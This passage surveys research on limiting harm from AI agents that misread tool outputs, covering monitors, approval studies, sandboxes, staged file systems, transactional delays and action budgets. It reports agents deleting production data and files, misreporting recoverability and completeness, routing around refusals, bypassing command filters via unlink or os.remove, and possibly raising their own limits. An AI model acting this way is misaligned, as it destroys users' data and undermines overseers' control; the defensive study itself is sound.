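Gurram tested a monitor that stopped the agent after a second tool error, or if the final answer contained a number that appeared in no tool result. The monitor took about 7 microseconds per run. On 600 tasks with GPT-4o-mini, it withheld 33.5% of the answers and reduced the share of tasks with a wrong answer from 55.8% to 32.8%. Withholding the same number of answers at random would have reduced it to 37.1%, so only about 4 of the 23 points came from choosing which answers to withhold.

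When the monitor stopped a run because of repeated tool errors, the agent had got the same task wrong without the monitor 85% of the time. When it stopped a run under the rule about numbers, this was true only 24% of the time, less than half the agent's overall error rate. This was partly because the rule treated list numbering and parts of dates as unsupported figures.

These results depend on grading by word matching. Gurram also graded 475 of the tasks with the stricter program, and on these the monitor reduced the number of correct answers from 144 to 41. The monitor withheld an answer on 186 tasks, and the agent had got 100 of those wrong without the monitor. Choosing 186 tasks at random would be expected to find 130 wrong answers. Part of this shortfall may be chance variation between the two sets of runs, but it gives no evidence that the monitor picked out wrong answers.

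The monitor also couldn't detect the altered requests from Gurram's main experiment, because they produce no error message and the numbers in the answer do come from a tool result.

### Checking answers against tool results

Kaynar and colleagues built a more elaborate monitor. Once an error appeared, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviewed each of the agent's steps and could suggest another approach. Before the agent gave its final answer, ordinary code checked whether any of the main values appeared in a tool result, and recalculated sums, averages and counts from the rows the agent had retrieved. A model then checked only whether the answer addressed the right question. If any check failed, the agent could revise its answer once.

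| Outcome | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 45.6% | 56.3% |
| Wrong answer stated as fact | 17.3% | 10.8% |
| Honest failure | 37.1% | 33.0% |

The share of correct answers rose, so withholding answers can't explain this result. But some of the improvement may come from a stronger model's advice rather than from checking. The two Llama agents gained the most. With the monitor, Claude Haiku 4.5 made fewer confident errors, but its share of correct answers fell by 5.7 percentage points. The monitor also added an average of 6.4 model calls to runs in which the agent took 11 steps.

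An early version of the check asked a model whether the answer was made up. The model objected 118 times, including 46 times to wrong answers and 39 times to correct ones. It couldn't verify the answers, so the check added little.

The monitor helped much less when a tool had returned incomplete data, lowering confident wrong answers only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In 224 of 324 such runs, it never acted because no error message had appeared. Recalculating a total from half the rows only reproduces the agent's wrong total.

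Three differences help explain why this monitor did better than Gurram's. It flagged an answer as unsupported only if none of the main values appeared in the tool results, while Gurram's stopped the agent for a single unmatched number. It recalculated totals, since a correct total may not appear in any tool result. It also let the agent try again, in tasks designed to have a second route to the answer. The click guard's results are harder to compare with either, because Liu and colleagues measured single decisions, not whether the agent completed its task.

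### When every check passes

In July 2026, a blogger told an agent to tidy up a folder of notes. The agent put the web addresses from the notes into a table and deleted 474 files. *What My Checks Missed After an AI Agent Deleted 474 Files* recounts that the blogger checked the agent's report by counting the deletions, opening the four files the agent had kept, and comparing about eight rows of the table with the original notes, and that everything matched.

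But 196 addresses were missing. The agent's program had taken only the first address from each note, and 90 notes contained more than one. Checking all 723 rows would not have revealed the omission, because every row was correct and the missing addresses had no rows.

The blogger's check relied on the same faulty list as the agent's report. It would have been better to start from the original notes. If each row came from a different note, eight notes chosen at random would have had about a 65% chance of including at least one with a missing address. A program that compared every address in the notes with the table would have found all the missing addresses. The blogger recovered them only because Git still had the deleted files.

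### Asking the user

People can catch errors that no program has a rule for, but only if they read what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's requests to take an action. Most requests are probably harmless, so this rate alone doesn't show carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, so they seem to examine plans more closely.

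Anthropic also tested this directly by replacing one request with a clearly dangerous command in coding sessions with 1,053 paid testers. Of these, 143 (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A classifier model that automatically allows or blocks each action stopped 89% of the same commands.

The testers knew that their own projects were not at risk, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in this test. Still, the test shows that independence isn't enough to make a check useful. The testers' mistakes were nearly independent of the classifier's, but the testers rejected so few commands that the two together would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, only six more than the classifier alone.

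Asking people to approve fewer actions doesn't necessarily make them more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated agent that sometimes went beyond its task. One group first wrote rules for what the agent could always do, what it could never do and when it had to ask. They received 10.9 requests on average, compared with 18 for people who reviewed every action, but they blocked a smaller share of the unwanted actions. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked.

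Even a user who reads an approval request carefully may not have enough information to judge it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that gaps in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For instance, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever code is in the script.

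With a perception error, the request may also repeat the agent's mistake. If an agent asks, "All 500 files have copies. Delete the old folder?", a user who trusts the first sentence has good reason to agree. The harness could instead count the files itself and display "480 of 500 files have copies". In the earlier database example, it could look up db-7741 and show that it is the production database, whatever the agent called it. The user then has evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's reading.

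Rejecting a request doesn't always prevent the harm. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that agents usually look for another way to finish the task after a refusal. An agent that still believes the copy is complete may try to delete the folder with a different command, so the harness should also give it the correct file count.

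## Can limits on actions bound harm whatever the agent believes?

An agent that wrongly believes it has finished copying a folder may try several commands to delete the original. If its account has no permission to delete that folder, all of them fail. If deletion only moves the folder to a recycle bin, the user can restore it. The twenty uncopied files survive in both cases, although the agent's belief is still wrong. Limits like these lower the chance that a wrong action succeeds or does irreversible harm, even if the agent misreads tool outputs as often as before.

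How much a wrong action costs depends on how far someone can reverse it. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes four classes of action.

| Class | Example | Cost of reversing it |
|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | Listing a folder | None |
| Exactly reversible | Renaming a file | Usually small |
| Can be compensated | Booking a hotel that charges a cancellation fee | Always something |
| Can't be compensated | Sending an email that the recipient reads | Nobody can reverse it |

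Once an agent has taken an action in the last two classes, a better model or prompt can't undo the harm. Developers can only change the tools, for example by adding a way to cancel, or put irreversible steps last.

### Permissions and separate workspaces

The simplest limit is a narrow permission. If the agent's account can read the old folder but not delete it, the operating system rejects any attempt to delete it, whatever the agent believes. A separate workspace, or sandbox, restricts the agent's commands to certain files, so a mistaken deletion can destroy only those files.

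These limits often fail because agents also use a shell, which runs arbitrary commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of file damage, of which 77 involved shell commands that bypassed the rules for the harness's own file tools. In 52, the harness filtered commands by their text but missed their effects. For example, a filter that blocks `rm` doesn't stop `unlink`, `find -delete` or Python's `os.remove`.

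In 41 reports, sandboxes blocked legitimate work, such as running tests, but left the files inside them unprotected. Some harnesses offer to rerun a blocked command outside the sandbox, and users who see this offer often enough may switch the sandbox off.

### A file system that holds changes back

The same researchers built YoloFS, a Linux file system that sits between the agent and the real files. It controls what commands do to files rather than the wording of the commands, and it has three main functions.

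- **Staging:** When the agent changes a file, YoloFS stores the new version separately and leaves the original alone. At the end of the session, the user sees which files the agent created, changed, renamed or deleted, and accepts or discards the changes. The agent can't accept them itself.
- **Snapshots:** After each command, YoloFS saves the current state and shows the agent which files the command changed. The agent can return to an earlier state. YoloFS keeps the abandoned version too, in case going back was the mistake.
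- **Permissions for each path:** An agent can't unread a secret key, so staging doesn't help with reading. When a command tries to open a file that no rule covers, YoloFS can pause it and ask the user about that file. The user can turn the answer into a rule.

The list of changes doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs. After the first move in Gupta's session, such a list would have shown that the file had been renamed rather than put in a new folder.

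The researchers tested YoloFS with Claude Code on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Without YoloFS, the agent let the damage happen in ten tasks. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. It accepted the damage as normal in the other three, including one in which a deployment script copied the source code and then deleted the original. The real files were still intact, but the test didn't measure whether users would have spotted the problem. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so the lists of changes were short.

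YoloFS interfered little with ordinary work. On 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with it and 98% without it, and the average number of questions to the user fell from 0.9 to 0.4 per task. Reading and writing speeds stayed within 2% of those of an ordinary file system. In a larger programming job, accepting changes to more than 100,000 files took an extra 3.5 seconds.

Undo only works if somebody notices the damage in time. Among the reports of actual harm and demonstrated attacks that made clear whether users noticed in time, users noticed late in 10% of cases and not at all in 8%.

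The agent may also be wrong about whether an action can be undone. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes how a Replit agent deleted a production database and told its owner that a rollback was impossible. The owner tried one anyway and recovered the data. Vanlightly argues that recovery may have to rely on systems outside the agent, because the error that caused the damage can also misdirect the agent's attempt to repair it.

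### Delaying emails and payments

A file system can't undo a sent email, but software can delay sending it. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) groups an agent's steps into transactions. It carries out reversible steps, such as a refundable booking, immediately and cancels them if the transaction fails. It holds emails and payments until the rest of the transaction is ready. It also protects against some outdated observations by recording what the agent read and canceling the transaction if another agent's transaction has since changed that information.

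In one experiment, agents tried to send 500 emails that should not have gone out, for example because a tool had failed or the data was out of date. *Atomix* stopped all 500 and still delivered 500 valid emails. A method that tried to compensate for errors afterwards let 400 of the invalid emails through. But when the researchers gave emails the wrong class, *Atomix* let 300 through.

Software could detect these errors, but if an agent misreads an address and every step succeeds, the email still goes to the wrong person after a short delay. *Atomix* leaves checks of meaning to an optional test that developers write. *Cordon* (2026) also holds back external effects until a transaction passes its checks, and once they are released it can only record or compensate for them.

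*MemTX* (2026) ties the delay to the agent's recorded beliefs. For instance, it blocks a refund while the record that the customer is eligible is still tentative. This keeps the agent from acting on an unchecked guess, but a belief can pass its checks and still be false.

### Conditions that the tool checks

A tool can also compare a request with the actual state of the world. A safer version of the earlier `delete_database` tool might work like this:

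```
delete_database(name, id):
    stop unless id belongs to the database called name
    stop unless that database is marked "test"
    stop unless a backup newer than its last change exists
    delete the database
```

The first condition catches a mismatched identifier, as in the earlier example. If the agent takes both the name and the identifier from the production record, the second condition stops the deletion. The third allows the deletion to be undone if the first two fail.

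The tool has to check and delete in one operation. Otherwise, a colleague could add records after the check and lose them in the deletion. The backup also has to be usable, and a recent date doesn't guarantee that it is. A stricter tool could require a recent, successful test of restoring the backup. Published measurements of how much such conditions reduce harm are hard to find.

### Rules for many tools

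Developers don't always control the tools their agents use. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) puts the limits in a separate layer that checks each action before it runs. Each rule specifies an event, a condition and a response. For example, before the agent transfers money, the software checks whether the recipient is a verified family member and, if not, asks the user whether to proceed. A rule can also stop the agent, take a predefined action or have the model reconsider.

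The researchers tested this on simulated household robots that received dangerous instructions. Without rules, the robots carried out 15% to 79% of the instructions in nine of ten hazard categories and none in the tenth. Adding rules prevented the robots from carrying out any of them, but lowered success on harmless tasks from 58.6% to 54.3%. Checking a rule took less than 3 milliseconds on average. The researchers had written the rules from descriptions of the dangers in the test, so the rules might not stop new kinds of danger.

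In a test of coding agents, rules that OpenAI's o1 model wrote from examples caught 87% of the risky programs. Some rules failed because they covered only the sensitive files named in the examples. A rule generated for robots banned all pouring, even to water a plant.

### Which data are production data?

The handwritten pouring rule allows a robot to pour only onto listed objects, such as houseplants. This stops the robot from pouring water onto a laptop it recognizes. But if the robot mistakes the laptop for a houseplant and the rule relies on the robot's label, the rule allows the robot to pour.

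A rule that protects production databases has the same weakness because, like the agent, it depends on correct information about which databases are production. If someone has marked one "test" by mistake, the tool above will delete it.

A rule based on database labels can still be safer than relying on the agent's judgment, because the agent has to interpret a database's record each time it acts and may misread it each time. A person can check the labels once, before any agent starts work, and restrict who may change them. The rule can also treat every unlabelled database as production, so that a missing label causes a delay instead of a loss.

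Sometimes a rule can use a fact that is easier to establish. Suppose an agent may delete only databases that it created during the current session. The harness can record each creation itself, so nobody has to decide what counts as production. But the agent then can't delete old test databases, which may be what the user wanted. The rule also doesn't protect live data that the agent has moved into a database it created.

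### Tracing a value to its source

A correct tool call also needs the right arguments. She, Liang and Kang proposed tracing arguments to their sources, and She and colleagues implemented the proposal as ProvenanceGuard. In three stages, a language model checks whether the chosen tool fits the task, whether the user's request or an earlier tool result supports each argument, and whether the context allows only one reasonable action. The model doesn't see the agent's choice in the last stage, so it can't simply justify that choice.

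She and her colleagues compared this with asking a model once whether an action was right. The percentages are averages over 11 models, and the costs are averages over four.

| | Single question | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty runs missed, mostly vague requests | 44.3% | 2.1% |
| Faulty runs missed, office tasks | 32.4% | 18.7% |
| Successful office runs interrupted | 31.2% | 13.0% |
| Cost per run | $0.003 | $0.011 |

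The office tasks are more relevant to perception errors because they included more wrong tools and arguments. ProvenanceGuard missed almost a fifth of the faulty runs in these tasks. It also doesn't trace text that the agent composes, such as the body of an email. It counts a false tool result as support, so an agent that acts on a false "500 of 500 copied" can pass every stage.

### Keeping data away from the plan

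Google DeepMind's CaMeL, from 2025, tracks sources with ordinary software instead of a model's judgement. Its purpose is to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request and writes a short program that carries it out. It never sees the untrusted text.
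2. A "quarantined" model reads that text and extracts values from it, such as an email address. It can't call tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and attaches a label to each value that records where it came from and who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks the labels against the developer's policies and allows or blocks the call.

Hidden instructions therefore can't add a step to the program, but they can still change a value that the quarantined model returns, so CaMeL needs the labels and policies. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard test, with comparable performance on the tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that CaMeL will reduce usefulness less as models get better at planning and writing code.

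The guarantee limits where data may go but doesn't ensure that the data are correct. Suppose the program looks up Bob's address in a chat channel and sends him a message. The channel contains his old address and his new one, and the quarantined model returns the old one. Both addresses have the same source, so they get the same label, and a policy based on that label can't block the old address without also blocking the new one.

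A misread value can also decide which part of the program runs. If the program contains "if the copy is complete, delete the old folder", the quarantined model can trigger the deletion just by misreading 480 as 500. The deletion was part of the plan, so the software carries it out unless a policy forbids it.

*CaMeLoT* adds a check of the whole program before it starts. Its rules can require one step before another, such as confirming which computer is affected before disconnecting it from the network. A similar rule could require counting the copied files before any deletion. This rule would ensure the count happens, but not that the model reads it correctly. The check also simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe programs.

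### At most k irreversible actions

Suppose that software lets an agent take at most k irreversible actions, and that none of them can cost more than L. If the agent takes n of these actions, with losses X₁ to Xₙ, then

total loss = X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₙ ≤ n·L ≤ k·L.

Limits on actions can bound harm whatever the error rate, even if the errors aren't independent. For example, an agent limited to five payments a day of up to $200 each can pay out at most $1,000 a day.

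| Chance that each payment is wrong | Average daily loss, at most | Largest possible daily loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10 | $1,000 |
| 10% | $100 | $1,000 |
| 100% | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Better perception lowers the average loss, but the limit caps the loss even if the agent gets every payment wrong. The drawback is that the agent needs help to make a sixth payment or pay a $201 bill.

The $1,000 bound applies to one agent for one day. Over 250 working days the bound is $250,000, and for 50 such agents it is $12.5 million. All 50 might also make the same mistake at once, for example if they all read the same false price.

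Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated a similar case. Fifty purchasing agents could each place orders of up to $50,000, and their company could tolerate total losses of $250,000. When a price alert led many of them to buy at once, every order passed its individual limit, but the total exposure averaged 2.4 times what the company could tolerate. With 1,000 agents, it was 48 times the tolerable amount. A shared budget kept the total within the company's tolerance in all 300 runs. It let through all the ordinary orders placed before the alert but only 14% of the orders in the rush. Once the agents had used up the budget, even ordinary orders had to wait for the next period.

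Choosing L is harder when part of a loss is recoverable. The simulation counted each order against the limit at 52% of its value, because the loss after refunds was expected to be no higher in 95% of cases. Since this is an estimate rather than a maximum, losses can still exceed the limit. They did so in 59% of runs when the event that caused the rush also cut the average recovery from 75% to 25%. Counting the full value would avoid this, but in a test that mixed refundable and final orders, counting them by type let through 1.8 times as much business. It may be impossible to set a reliable L for a leaked password or a deleted database, in which case limiting the number of such actions does not limit the loss.

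### What the enforcing software must do

The k·L bound replaces assumptions about the agent with assumptions about the software that enforces the limit.

- **It must control every irreversible action.** *Atomix* doesn't protect against calls that bypass it. YoloFS avoids this problem for files by making itself the only file system that the agent's commands can reach. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 cases of agents overspending on model use, finds that a cap enforced by the model's provider is stronger than one in the developer's own program, because other code can bypass the latter.
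- **It must count an action before allowing it.** In Mohammadi's simulation, a circuit breaker that stopped the agents only after losses appeared let them reach 2.2 times the limit when the reports arrived late.
- **It must keep the count correct.** Two agents that act at the same moment must not both use the last payment, and a crash must not reset the count to zero.
- **It must classify actions without relying on the agent.** When simulated attackers passed off final transfers as refundable, losses exceeded the limit in 77% of runs. Mohammadi proposes that the software identify each action from the tool and the request, and charge unknown actions at the highest rate that could apply.
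- **It must keep the limits out of the agent's reach.** An agent that can edit its own settings file might raise k while trying to fix what it believes is a configuration error.

Even software that meets all these conditions limits only what the agent does through its tools. If the agent misreads a bank statement and tells the user that a supplier is still owed $50,000, the user may pay the supplier a second time, even though the agent has used none of its five payments.
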